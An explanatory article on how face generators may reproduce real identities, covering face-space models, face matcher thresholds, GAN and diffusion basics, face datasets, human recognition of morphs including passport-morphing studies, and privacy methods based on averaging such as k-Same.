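# How generative models reproduce real identities through blending and interpolation

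## Faces, identities and image generators: the basics

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. When a generator is trained on photographs of faces, some of the faces it makes look like a real person from those photographs, without copying any one photograph. Most people assume that generated faces belong to nobody, and a well-known website that displays them is called This Person Does Not Exist. One possible explanation for the resemblance is that the generator blends what it learned from many photographs, and the result ends up close to a particular person.

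In *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN, a face generator from NVIDIA, on between 40,000 and 80,000 photographs from VGGFace2, a public collection of named people. A second network matched each generated face to the person in the training set it most resembled, and the researchers placed three photographs of that person beside it. Some pairings show only a loose likeness. In others the generated face shares the person's distinctive features, although the images are quite different. Searching the training set for a copy of the generated picture would therefore miss the match, though searching for the person might well find it.

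### Four outcomes that look alike

Identity means who a face belongs to, as distinct from any one photograph of that person. A generated face can come to look like a real person in four ways.

The simplest way for a generator to reproduce a real identity is memorisation, which means copying a particular training image almost exactly. Researchers can confirm this by finding a single training photograph that matches the output in pose, lighting and background.

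Identity leakage is the appearance of a training identity (a real person whose photographs went into training) in a generated face, whether or not the generator copied any photograph. The comparison is now between people, so a new pose or a different haircut does not count against it. A memorised portrait also leaks an identity, but the reverse need not hold. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, give the term a more practical definition: identity leakage occurs when face recognition software scores a generated face as so similar to a real one, from the data used to train or steer the generator, that it treats the two as the same person. This is easier to measure, though it makes the answer depend on the software. (Papers on face swapping use the phrase for something else, as in *MYSTIQUE* (2026), where it means that the person in the original footage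 shows through after the swap.)

A generator can also depict a particular person when a user types a name or supplies a photograph. The likeness may draw on training photographs of that person or only on the supplied photograph, in which case the person may not appear in the training data.

Finally, a generated face can resemble a real person by chance, just as strangers can resemble each other, even if the generator never trained on photographs of that person. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) lists unrelated people who look alike, along with identical twins and relatives, among the persistent difficulties in face recognition.

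Of these four, memorisation looks like the opposite of blending, because a copy has one source. It is less obvious whether blending can produce the other three. A mixture of several people might match one of the contributors, a person the user asked for, or somebody who contributed nothing. Telling these apart requires a way to measure how similar two faces are.

### Face space and the average face

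Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used a model called face space, in which each face is a point and similar faces lie close together. Each dimension is a way in which faces vary, such as face shape, the distance between the eyes, or age, though the model does not specify which dimensions to use. The average face, which has the average value on every dimension, is at the centre. Faces are densest near the centre and become sparser farther out, so a typical face has many near neighbours and a distinctive face has few.

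The model comes in two versions. One describes a face by its direction and distance from the average face. The other drops the average and uses only the distances between individual faces. For mixtures the version with an average is convenient because it supplies a scale. If **a** is the average face and **p** is the face of a given person, then every point

f(s) = **a** + s(**p** − **a**)

lies on the straight line through the two, and s is the identity strength: 0% at the average face, 100% at the person. Values above 100% give a caricature, which exaggerates whatever sets the person apart.

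A morph is an image made by mixing two or more faces in stated proportions. For two people **p** and **q**, with a share t of the first, it corresponds to the point t**p** + (1 − t)**q**. Morph proportions are easy to confuse with identity strength. A half-and-half morph of Anna and Berta lies midway between the two women, whereas Anna at 50% identity strength lies midway between Anna and the average face. Both are morphs, but a viewer could recognize Berta instead of Anna in the first, while the average face in the second is nobody in particular.

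Real morphs only approximate this arithmetic. Mixing two photographs pixel by pixel produces ghosted outlines unless the software first aligns the features, and nobody knows the exact coordinates the human mind uses. Face space is best treated as a conceptual model for reasoning about blends.

### How a face matcher decides

A face matcher is software that scores how likely two face images are to show the same person. It has its own face space, with coordinates that one can read off.

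The matcher uses a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in many current systems) that can be compared with those of other images. Training on labelled photographs moves the embeddings of one person's pictures closer together and those of different people further apart, so a change in lighting or expression should alter the embedding only slightly. To enrol a person, the system stores their embedding, which it later compares with the embedding of each new photograph. Kim and colleagues point out that an embedding combines every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, and that it is hard to tell afterwards which cues led to a match.

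The usual comparison is cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1 for how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths together. In an example with three numbers per embedding instead of 512, photograph A has (2, 1, 2), B has (1, 2, 2) and C has (2, −1, −2). Each list has length √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. A and B score (2 + 2 + 4)/9 = 0.89, so they point in nearly the same direction. A and C score (4 − 1 − 4)/9 = −0.11, so they are close to perpendicular.

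To turn a similarity score into a decision, the operator sets a match threshold, the score above which the matcher treats two images as showing the same person. The standard way to choose the threshold is to start from an acceptable error rate. *WebFace260M* (2022), a face recognition benchmark, uses the two customary error measures. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of image pairs showing the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

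Borsukiewicz and colleagues chose their threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, which Frontex, the European border agency, recommends for automated border gates. They scored pairs of different people from a public test collection and found the value that only one pair in a thousand exceeds. For a matcher called EdgeFace, this was 0.2316. If a generated face scores 0.25 against a photograph of a real person, EdgeFace classifies the two as the same person. At 0.21 it would classify them as different people, although the two scores are almost equally strong evidence.

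Two unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so most pairs of strangers score somewhere near zero. A threshold of 0.2316 is therefore less lenient than it may seem on a scale that runs to 1. That threshold applies to only one matcher. Another network arranges faces differently and needs its own, so a similarity score means little without the name of the matcher and the corresponding false match rate (FMR). An FMR of 0.1% applies to a single comparison, so a search through a large collection can be expected to return some chance matches.

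When a collection has several photographs of one person, researchers can represent that person as a single point by averaging the photographs' embeddings and rescaling the result to length one. Distances to this point reflect the person's identity, while distances to an individual embedding also reflect features specific to that photograph.

### How a GAN turns noise into a face

A matcher goes from a picture to a list of numbers. A generator goes the other way, from random numbers to a picture.

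A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Training repeatedly adjusts the generator so that more of its images pass as real, and the discriminator so that it catches more of them, until the generated faces look convincing. The photographs influence the generator only through the discriminator's output. After training, the generator no longer needs the discriminator and turns each new latent code into a new face.

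The latent space is the space of all these codes. In StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced, there are two, each with 512 dimensions. A small network first translates the random code **z** into an intermediate code **w**, and **w** then controls every layer of the network that draws the image. The layers divide the work by scale:

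- The coarse layers settle pose, general hair style and face shape.
- The middle layers settle smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open.
- The fine layers mainly settle the colour scheme.

A separate noise input places individual hairs and freckles, and it leaves the identity alone.

Interpolation means moving in a straight line from one latent code to another, which produces a series of faces that change step by step from the first to the last. Unlike morphing two photographs, the generator creates each face as a new image, without ghosted outlines, and the face need not be a simple mixture of the two ends. Karras and colleagues note that features absent from both endpoints can appear in the middle of the path. They designed the intermediate code **w** partly to make such paths smoother.

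StyleGAN also has an average face. Averaging **w** over many random codes gives a central point, which corresponds to a sort of average of the training faces, and the formula

**w**′ = **w̄** + ψ(**w** − **w̄**)

moves any generated face towards it as ψ shrinks from 1 to 0. This has the same form as identity strength. It would be a mistake to equate them, though, since halfway in the latent space need not be halfway for a human viewer or for a matcher.

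### How a diffusion model turns noise into a face

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to each photograph, from a little to so much that the picture is no longer visible. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in the resulting images.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a small part of it, and the result goes back into the network for the next step. Early steps fix the broad layout, such as the position and outline of the head, and later ones fill in detail. At each step, the model moves the noisy image in a direction that makes it more like the training data. This direction is called the score and has an exact formula. It is unrelated to a matcher's similarity score. Whatever the model retains of the people in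 the training set is in the network's weights, and the program never looks up a stored photograph.

Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, carry out these steps on a compressed version of the image and expand it to full size at the end. In these models, "latent space" refers to the compressed images, whereas in a GAN it refers to the input codes.

### Conditioning

A GAN or a diffusion model produces a random face unless it is given extra input, called conditioning, that steers the result. In a text-to-image model, this input is a written description, which may include a person's name. A generator can also be trained with a label for each person in the collection, and then produce a new image for any label. It can also take a face embedding from a matcher and generate a face that matches it.

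Fixing the condition and varying the noise produces many pictures meant to show one person. Researchers use this to build synthetic face datasets, which are collections of generated faces, grouped into invented people, for training or testing face matchers. The condition may still come from a real person, since an embedding can be computed from a real person's photograph and a label can stand for a real person in the training data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore treat conditioning as a route by which a real identity can enter a generated face, separate from the photographs used to train the generator.

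### Four collections of real faces

Most measurements come from generators trained on a few public image collections. What researchers can measure depends on whether the pictures are labeled with the person's identity.

| Collection | Images | People | Images per person (average) | People labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 70,000 | unknown | unknown | no |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 10,177 | about 20 | yes, on request |
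| CASIA-WebFace | 494,414 | 10,575 | about 47 | yes |
| WebFace4M | 4.2 million | 205,990 | about 20 | yes |

Karras and colleagues assembled FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) for StyleGAN from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. According to NVIDIA's *ffhq dataset* page, the accompanying data list each picture's photographer, title and licence but do not identify the person pictured. NVIDIA checked for duplicate images, but FFHQ may still contain different photographs of the same person, so the exact number of people in it is unknown. Researchers can look for the FFHQ image nearest to a generated face, but they cannot check the result against other pictures known to show the same person.

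Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face images, to train software that recognises attributes such as eyeglasses or a moustache (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). Each image has 40 attribute labels. Identity labels are separate, and MMLAB offers them for research purposes only on its *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page.

Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) built CASIA-WebFace, described in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, from celebrity photographs on the film database IMDb. They started from the main photograph on each celebrity's page, assigned the other faces by name tag and similarity, and corrected errors by hand. The number of pictures per person varies widely.

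WebFace4M is a tenth of a collection of 42 million images of about two million people. To build that collection, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WebFace260M*, the first version of the benchmark paper, ran an image search for some four million celebrity names and obtained 260 million faces, many of them of the wrong person. They then used a face recognition network to clean the results, keeping the largest group of similar faces for each name and merging two names into one person when their average embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

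None of these labels is fully reliable. Zhu and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of the cleaned images are mislabeled, a rate similar to that of CASIA-WebFace. Some errors put one person under two names, so a pair of photographs labeled as two strangers may show the same person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues warn that such pairs make real strangers look more alike than they are.

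## How much of a person a morph must contain before people recognise them

A blend reproduces someone's identity only if a viewer or a face matcher takes it for that person. Psychologists measure how much of the person human viewers need by showing them a graded series of morphs and counting their answers. The results vary widely. In one experiment, viewers could identify a person at about a tenth of full identity strength. In another, viewers shown an equal blend of a friend and a stranger chose the stranger more often.

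### Building a morph series and reading the curve

The experimenter first marks the same landmarks on both photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the jaw, so that the morphing software can match the two faces. Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues (2020), in *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, placed about 150 on each face. For each morph, the software calculates an intermediate position for every landmark, stretches both photographs to fit, and mixes their colours in the chosen proportion. Nine morphs in steps of 10% range from 10% to 90% of one person.

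A series between the average face and a person works the same way, with the average in place of the second photograph. Dakin and Omigie (2009), in *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity*, applied the identity-strength formula to the position of each landmark. Suppose the corner of the mouth is 100 pixels from the left edge in the average face and 108 in the person's face. At an identity strength of 50%, the software puts it at 104, and at 125%, which produces a caricature, at 110. At −100% it is at 92, equally far from the average on the opposite side. Psychologists call this the anti-face. Features that are larger than average in the person are smaller than average in the anti-face, which looks like an ordinary and quite different individual.

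Experimenters measure a recognition curve by showing each morph many times and plotting how often viewers name the person against the proportion of that person in the morph. The curve is usually S-shaped, low when the morph contains little of the person, high when it contains a lot, and steep in between. The threshold is a chosen point on the steep part. When viewers have two possible answers, a natural choice is the morph for which the answers split evenly. If viewers name the person for 41% of the 50% morphs and 79% of the 60% morphs, drawing a straight line between those points puts the threshold at about 52%. Other experimenters use the steepest point of a fitted curve, or the level at which viewers are right 82% of the time, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how it was chosen.

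### From the average face towards a person

*The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects* (Ross and Palmeri, 2016) describes a classic 2001 experiment in which viewers learned to identify four people. The experimenters built an average face from three-dimensional scans of 200 people, then showed weakened versions of the four faces for a fifth of a second each, at identity strengths from −10% to 35%. Viewers said which of the four each face most resembled. On the average face itself they scored 25%, the same as guessing. From about a third of full strength upwards, nearly all viewers were right every time. The threshold, defined here as the steepest point of the curve plotting accuracy against identity strength, was 11%.

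The 11% figure is very low, and the task explains much of that. The viewers had practised on the same four faces over about twenty hour-long sessions and only had to pick one of them, so a slight hint of the right face was enough. Somebody who comes across a generated face has no shortlist, so 11% is probably close to the least that could ever suffice, and well below what they would need to recognise a person.

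The experiment's better-known result is that the same picture can look like nobody in particular or like a specific person, depending on the picture viewers saw just before. The experimenters showed an anti-face at −80% strength for five seconds and then flashed a test face. If the test face lay on the same line through the average, the whole curve moved towards lower strengths by about 12.5 percentage points, which put the threshold slightly on the anti-face side of the average. After looking at the anti-face of one of the four people, viewers identified the average face as that person more than 60% of the time. The anti-face of one of the other three made a weak test face harder to identify. Viewers with less than an hour's exposure to the faces showed a smaller shift in the same direction. Strobach and Carbon's (2013) review, *Face Adaptation Effects*, lists several later studies that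 replicated the effect.

Many psychologists took the shift as evidence that the brain stores an average face and codes other faces as departures from it. Ross and Palmeri tested this by fitting three simulated models to the data, one that stores only individual faces and two that refer to an average. The model with no stored average reproduced the shift as well as the others, because an average is implicit in how the stored faces are distributed. The result supports identity strength as a useful scale for describing faces but leaves open how the brain represents them.

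Dakin and Omigie used an odd-one-out task to test whether equal steps towards a person's face are equally noticeable. They warped the average of 64 men's photographs towards the face shape of individual men, so every face had the same skin and colouring and differed only in geometry. Each trial showed three faces for half a second. Two were identical, at a fixed identity strength, and the third was somewhat closer to the same man. The program adjusted the difference until the observer picked the odd face 82% of the time.

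The four observers, two of whom were the researchers, generally needed the smallest increase when the faces already had an intermediate identity strength. The increase they needed was larger near the average face and rose somewhat again towards the full face and beyond. The best level differed from face to face, and one of the four faces hardly showed the pattern. The optimum disappeared when the faces were upside down or in photographic negative, so it probably reflects how people see faces rather than a general sensitivity to distortion.

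In a control experiment, one of the observers had to detect traces of one man, face 43, in pictures that already contained a varying amount of another, face 28. The more of face 28 the pictures contained, the more of face 43 they needed before the observer noticed it. Face 28 masked face 43, so by this measure a given amount of a person should be easier to see in an otherwise average face than in one that already looks like somebody else.

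### Sharp boundaries between known faces

When both ends of a morph series are real people, viewers do not always see a gradual change. In *Categorical effects in the perception of faces*, Beale and Keil (1995) made morph series between familiar faces and asked viewers to label the morphs and to tell neighbouring ones apart. Viewers were best at telling two morphs apart when the morphs lay on opposite sides of the point where the label changed. For example, a 40% and a 60% morph are easier to tell apart than a 10% and a 30% morph, although the physical difference is the same. Psychologists call this categorical perception. The effect was larger for more familiar pairs of faces.

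It is less clear whether strangers' faces also produce categorical perception. Angeli, Davidoff and Valentine, in *Face familiarity, distinctiveness, and categorical perception*, found none for unfamiliar identities in four experiments. They also identified a possible source of false positives. If one end of the series is a distinctive face, viewers perceive equal steps of morphing as unequal, which can look like a category boundary. *Categorical Perception for Unfamiliar Faces* suggests that a boundary does appear once viewers have learned the two original faces well enough. Someone who knows both people in a blend will tend to see one or the other, whereas someone who knows neither has no ready categories to sort it into.

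In the second experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, viewers matched a 60/40 morph to the larger contributor 82% of the time when both contributors were their friends, and 73% of the time when both were strangers.

### A friend mixed with a stranger

That study was mainly designed to find out what happens when the viewer knows only one of the two people. People recognise friends in squeezed, blurred or badly lit pictures, so they might recognise a friend who makes up only half of a morph. But knowing someone for a long time might also make viewers quicker to notice that something is off.

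In the first experiment, 15 graduate students at Dartmouth College saw morphs between three fellow students they all knew and three similar-looking strangers. Each morph appeared for one second, then the two original faces replaced it and the viewer chose the one that looked more like the morph. Each viewer saw every morph 12 times. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 15 women who each brought two friends to be photographed, so every viewer had her own set of familiar faces. The researchers also made morphs that included the viewer's own face.

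The table gives the percentage of answers that named the more familiar person at three morph levels. The last column gives the morph level at which answers would split evenly, estimated from a straight line between the 50% and 60% results.

| Morph series | 40% of the familiar person | 50% | 60% | Even split at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger to friend, first experiment | 16% | 41% | 79% | 52% |
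| Stranger to friend, second experiment | 13% | 36% | 78% | 53% |
| Friend to own face | 17% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| Stranger to own face | 11% | 30% | 59% | 57% |

At the midpoint, viewers chose the stranger more often than the friend, and anyone else more often than themselves. The samples are small, and in the first experiment the gap from an even split was 8.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 18. The gap was larger in the second experiment, which used a different set of friends, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

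Measured in morph shares, however, the shift is modest. A friend must make up perhaps 52% or 53% of the morph for half of the answers to be "friend". The steepness of the curve matters more. As the friend's share increases from 40% to 60%, the proportion of "friend" answers rises from about one in seven to nearly four in five.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because familiarity stretches face space around a known face. Someone who has seen a friend in many conditions knows how the face can vary and which features do not belong to it, much as relatives can tell identical twins apart. *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space* (Faerber, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) provides independent support for the stretching. In that study, 24 students in Jena rated how typical faces looked. Some faces belonged to international celebrities such as David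 Beckham, and others to Austrian celebrities whom the students did not know. The students also rated each face's anti-face, which lies exactly as far from the average in the opposite direction. They rated the unknown Austrians about as typical as their anti-faces, but the famous faces as much less typical than their own anti-faces, as if knowing a face had moved it away from the average.

A friend of one contributor is therefore somewhat less likely to see that person in an even two-way blend than the 50% share would suggest. Viewers still picked their friend in more than a third of the trials at the midpoint. The task gave them only two answers and displayed both originals, so it cannot show how often a friend would notice the likeness unprompted, or say "that looks a bit like her, but it isn't her".

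Strangers have no memory of the person, so they cannot recognise the face in the everyday sense and can only compare it with a photograph.

### Why strangers match photographs badly

People are poor at matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, even when nobody has altered the pictures. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* (Ali and Chien, 2025) describes a 2011 study in which participants sorted photographs of two Dutch celebrities by identity. Dutch participants, who knew the celebrities, correctly made two piles, while British participants, who did not, split each person's photographs into several.

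Ali and Chien ran the same kind of test in Taiwan with 73 adults from Taiwan, Pakistan and various other countries. Each sorted 40 photographs of two Taiwanese celebrities and 40 of two Pakistani ones. Taiwanese and Pakistani participants made fewer piles for the celebrities from their own country, while the international group, who knew none of the four men, showed no such difference. The Taiwanese and Pakistani groups always sorted the unfamiliar set first, so practice may partly explain why they made fewer piles for the familiar one.

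Photographs of one person vary a lot with lighting, expression, hairstyle and age, and a viewer who has never met the person cannot know which differences to ignore. The viewer may take two pictures of one person for two people, or accept a picture of somebody else as the same person. The second mistake makes a morph easier to accept, because the viewer can attribute slight differences from a real photograph to a different camera or a different day.

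### When viewers accept a morph as an ID photograph

The clearest measurements come from research on passport fraud. In a morphing attack, one person applies for a passport with a photograph that mixes their own face with someone else's, and both people then try to travel on it.

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 people to act as passport officers. Each judged 49 pairs of photographs, one of a traveller and one from a passport. The passport showed the traveller, a different person, or a morph containing 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the traveller. The instructions did not mention morphs. Participants accepted the 50/50 morphs as the traveller 68% of the time. They accepted 8% of the passport photographs that showed someone else and wrongly rejected 9% of the genuine ones.

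Acceptance of the 70% morphs did not differ significantly from acceptance of genuine photographs, so the 30% that came from another person went largely unnoticed. Below that, acceptance fell significantly at every step down to 10%. The decline was more gradual than a sharp category boundary would produce, as expected for viewers who had never learned the faces.

In a second experiment, 42 new participants first read a short explanation of morphing, saw an example, and learned to look for signs such as the ghostly outline of another face. They could now answer "match", "mismatch" or "morph". The share of 50/50 morphs accepted as a match fell to 21%, still above the 8% for photographs of the wrong person.

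The researchers changed the instructions and the available answers at the same time, so the result doesn't show that the warning made the likeness disappear. A viewer who saw both the traveller's likeness and a ghostly outline had to choose between "match" and "mismatch" in the first experiment, but could answer "morph" in the second. The 21% measures how many morphs still passed as genuine photographs. The 68% is the better guide to how often strangers see enough of a person in a 50% morph to accept it as a match.

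The ghostly outlines were also a flaw in the images. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, retouched their morphs to remove such traces and found that the benefit of training largely disappeared. They asked 80 people to find the morphs in arrays of ten faces, before and after a training task with feedback, and people did poorly both times. During training, they picked the morph out of a pair 51% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas participants in an earlier study with unretouched morphs managed 89% on the same task. In a further experiment, 40 people judged one image at a time. Those who had read a page of tips were right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had not, a difference that was not significant.

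The researchers then ran the test outside the laboratory. Forty-seven students approached a total of 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each person one passport-sized photograph and asked whether it was a picture of the student showing it. The photograph was of that student, another student who looked similar, or a 50/50 morph of the two.

| Photograph shown | "It is a photo of you" | "It is a morph" (asked after the tips) |
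|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
| 50/50 morph | 49% | 64% |
| The other person | 16% | 44% |

Before receiving any tips, participants had the chance to say why they might not accept the photograph as ID. Of the 470 who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned computer manipulation or something like it. After the tips, 64% correctly identified the morph, but over a third mistook a genuine photograph for one.

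Kramer and colleagues offer several reasons why their acceptance rate was lower than the earlier 68%. They had only 48 people to pair, so the pairs may have been less alike. Participants who make one decision about a person in front of them may also take more care than those who work through 49 trials on a screen, and a live face gives more information than a second photograph.

They also tested a simple computer program on the same kind of images. It reduced each picture to 67 numbers that captured most of the variation in its pixels, then combined them into the single score that best separated morphs from ordinary photographs. In each of 100 runs, it trained on 172 images and classified 20 new ones, averaging 68.4% correct. The program scored 1.01 on d′, a measure of sensitivity on which guessing scores 0, compared with 0.73 for the best human result, from the live test. Retouching had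 therefore left traces in the pixels that the program could use but people mostly could not.

Detecting a morph and recognising a person in it are separate abilities, and only the second matters for whether a generator has reproduced somebody. An image generator creates a face from scratch, so there is no reason to expect the particular traces that morphing software leaves. The acceptance rates are therefore likely to apply to generated blends better than the detection rates do.

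### Which models predict human judgements

Running a panel of viewers for every generated face is impractical, so it would help to have a program whose distances agree with human judgement. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training:

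- Two learned to identify people, one from the real photographs in VGGFace2 and one from computer-rendered faces.
- Two learned to compress face images and reconstruct them, again one on each type of image.
- One learned to work out the settings behind a rendered face, including its shape, skin texture, pose and lighting.
- One learned to sort everyday photographs into object categories, with no special training on faces.

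The researchers asked 864 people to rank face pairs, in sets of six, from "same person" to most dissimilar. They then checked how closely each network's ranking matched each person's.

On randomly chosen rendered faces seen from the front, the six networks did about equally well, so that test could not show which kind of training comes closest to human perception. The researchers therefore searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed, and also varied the head pose and the type of image. With these changes, the networks differed clearly. On rendered faces, the network that recovers shape and lighting was among the best. On photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, the network that had learned to identify people from real photographs did best. Across all conditions, these two tied for first with the object network.

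None of the six came close to the level that agreement among participants would allow. The results give some support to using a network trained on identities as a rough stand-in for human judgement of realistic generated faces, though with substantial error. The study tested only one network architecture and did not adjust the networks to fit human answers. Its participants also judged the similarity of unfamiliar faces, so the results do not show how well any network would predict a friend's reaction.

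### Why no single percentage holds

The recognition threshold depends first on what makes up the rest of the morph. In a series that starts at the average face, a morph containing 11% of a person contains no other specific person whom viewers could recognise instead. In a series between two people, the second person's features draw some answers toward that person, and answers split evenly near the middle of the series. A threshold measured in one kind of series therefore doesn't apply to the other.

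Tanaka and Corneille (2007), in *Typicality effects in face and object perception*, describe an atypicality bias, in which a 50/50 morph of a typical and an unusual face looks more like the unusual one. A common explanation is that an unusual face has few neighbours in face space, so people see a wider range of pictures as that face. Dakin and Omigie similarly found that observers generally needed a smaller increase in identity to notice a change when a face was more distinctive.

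The live test by Kramer and colleagues shows how large such imbalances can be. In 19 pairs, both contributors presented the same morph to different people, and only one pair had equal success. Acceptance of the morph ranged from 0% to 100% for individual students. Counting only the more successful person in each pair would raise average acceptance from 49% to 62%. The more distinctive contributor tended to be more successful, but the association was weak and, with so few pairs, could be a coincidence.

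Viewers also differ in skill. The 42 people whom Robertson and colleagues had warned about morphs each detected between 14% and 100% of the 50/50 morphs, and some who made no mistakes with ordinary pairs were very poor at detecting morphs. Ali and Chien found that people who did well on a standard test of face memory tended to sort unfamiliar photographs more accurately.

The acceptance rate also depends on how ready viewers are to say yes. In the live test, 49% of participants accepted the morph and 16% accepted a photograph of a different student, so about a third accepted the morph but would presumably have rejected the photograph. Stricter participants would have accepted both less often, even with the same amount of the student in the morph.

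## What averaging does to identity

Mixing images of two people weakens both identities, but adding more images does not necessarily weaken identity further. The effect depends on whose images are averaged. A within-person average combines many photographs of one person, which keeps the identity and removes differences in lighting, pose and expression, while a between-person average combines photographs of many people, which removes their individual identities and leaves a typical face.

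The same arithmetic produces both results. In face space, one can write any photograph as

photograph = **a** + **d** + **e**

where **a** is the average face, **d** is the person's departure from it, and **e** is whatever is particular to that photograph, such as a shadow or a smile. Averaging preserves what the images have in common and shrinks what differs, because differences in opposite directions cancel. If the differences are independent and similar in size, averaging n images shrinks them by a factor of √n, so 25 images leave about a fifth. Photographs of one person share **d** and differ in **e**. Photographs of different people differ in **d** as well and share only **a**.

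### Many photographs of one person

Burton, Jenkins, Hancock and White proposed that people who know a face well remember something like an average of that person's appearances. *Face Averages Enhance User Recognition for Smartphone Security* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2015) describes an experiment in which Jenkins and Burton later tested such averages on FaceVACS, a commercial face matcher. The matcher searched more than 30,000 photographs of over 3,000 celebrities for the closest match to a new picture. It found the right person for 54% of single photographs (20 each of 25 celebrities) and for every average of a celebrity's 20 photographs. Averages made only from photographs it had misidentified individually still succeeded 80% of the time, so those photographs must have contained usable information about identity that their other differences had obscured.

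Robertson and his co-authors tested the idea on a Samsung Galaxy S4, which could unlock when a face matched a stored picture of its owner. For each of ten celebrities, they morphed 30 photographs into an average. They then tried to unlock the phone with five other photographs of the same person. This worked 45% of the time when the phone had stored a single photograph and 68% when it had stored the average.

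Photographs of other celebrities never unlocked the phone, but only 50 of these impostor attempts were against a stored average. If the true acceptance rate were 5%, 50 attempts would still produce no acceptances about 8% of the time.

In a second experiment, ten volunteers took one selfie a day for a week and then tried to unlock the phone in person in six places. In the office, the staff room and the atrium, the average of the seven selfies worked for every volunteer, while single selfies sometimes failed. The average also helped outdoors, although the volunteers had taken all the selfies indoors. The experiment did not test whether impostors could unlock the phone.

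The benefit seems smaller for human viewers. Dunn, Kemp and White (2018), in *Search templates that incorporate within-face variation improve visual search for faces*, asked 26 students to find a person among 20 faces. The students succeeded 70% of the time after seeing an image averaged from 19 photographs and 66.3% after seeing one photograph. In a separate experiment, four photographs shown side by side raised the success rate from 69.3% to 75.7%. An average discards information about how a face varies, and that information may help people too.

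### Galton's composites

In the 1870s, the scientist Francis Galton averaged portraits of different people by overlaying them on one photographic plate, so that each contributed about equally. He hoped the composites would reveal the typical face of criminals and other groups. They did not, although averaging should have preserved any strong feature the group shared. Galton noticed instead that the composites were more attractive than the individual portraits.

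In 1990, two psychologists used a computer to make composites of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 faces. Judges found the 32-face composite the most attractive. Two 32-face composites look almost the same even when they have no faces in common, so each retains very little of any individual.

### Hiding people in averages: k-Same

If averaging removes identities, it might also protect privacy. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, developed a method called k-Same for sharing surveillance images without letting face recognition software identify the people in them. The user chooses a number k, and the program works through a collection that contains one aligned photograph per person:

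1. Pick a face and find the k faces closest to it, counting the face itself.
2. Average those k faces.
3. Put k copies of the average into the output, one for each original, and remove the k originals from the collection.
4. Repeat until fewer than 2k faces remain, then average all of those together.

Averaging groups of similar faces keeps more detail than averaging the whole collection. The method replaces each of the k faces in a group with the group's average, so the k output images are identical. This guarantees that no software can link an output image to the right original with a probability above 1/k, because nothing in the image shows which person it replaced. A program that gives all k copies the same name is right at most once.

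Suppose that a collection contains six people, k is 3, and a single number, the width of the mouth in pixels, describes each face.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 52 | 54 | 61 | 63 | 65 |
| Output | 52 | 52 | 52 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

Starting from A, the program groups A, B and C and replaces each with their average, 52. The other three become 63. An attacker who has all the originals will match every 52 to B and every 63 to E, and will be right one time in three.

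The example also shows that an anonymized image can still resemble a real person. The output for A and C looks exactly like B. An exact match is very unlikely in real images with thousands of pixels, but an average can still be much closer to one contributor than to the others, or close to somebody outside the collection. The 1/k limit concerns which person an image came from, so it does not prevent these resemblances.

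Newton and her co-authors tested the method on FERET, a collection of portraits from the US Army, with k between 2 and 100. Recognition stayed below 1/k throughout. Simpler disguises gave much weaker protection. A black bar over the eyes cut recognition from 100% to 2%, but recognition returned to 100% when the attacker drew the same bar on the reference photographs. Applying k-Same to the reference photographs did not restore recognition like this.

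### When the one-in-k limit fails

The guarantee requires that each person appear only once in the collection. If B contributes three photographs, with mouth widths of 51, 52 and 53, the three closest faces may all be B's. The program then produces a within-person average, the kind of image that made recognition easier on the smartphone. If m of the k images in a group show the same person, an attacker who names that person is right m times in k. In a group of six with three photographs each of two people, the attacker's chance is one in two instead of one in six.

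In *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, Gross and Sweeney tested k-Same on photographs of 203 people with three different expressions and found recognition well above the 1/k limit. When the photographs differed in lighting instead, recognition exceeded the limit at lower values of k. They also note that k-Same needs a fixed collection from the start, so it cannot directly process a single new picture or a live video.

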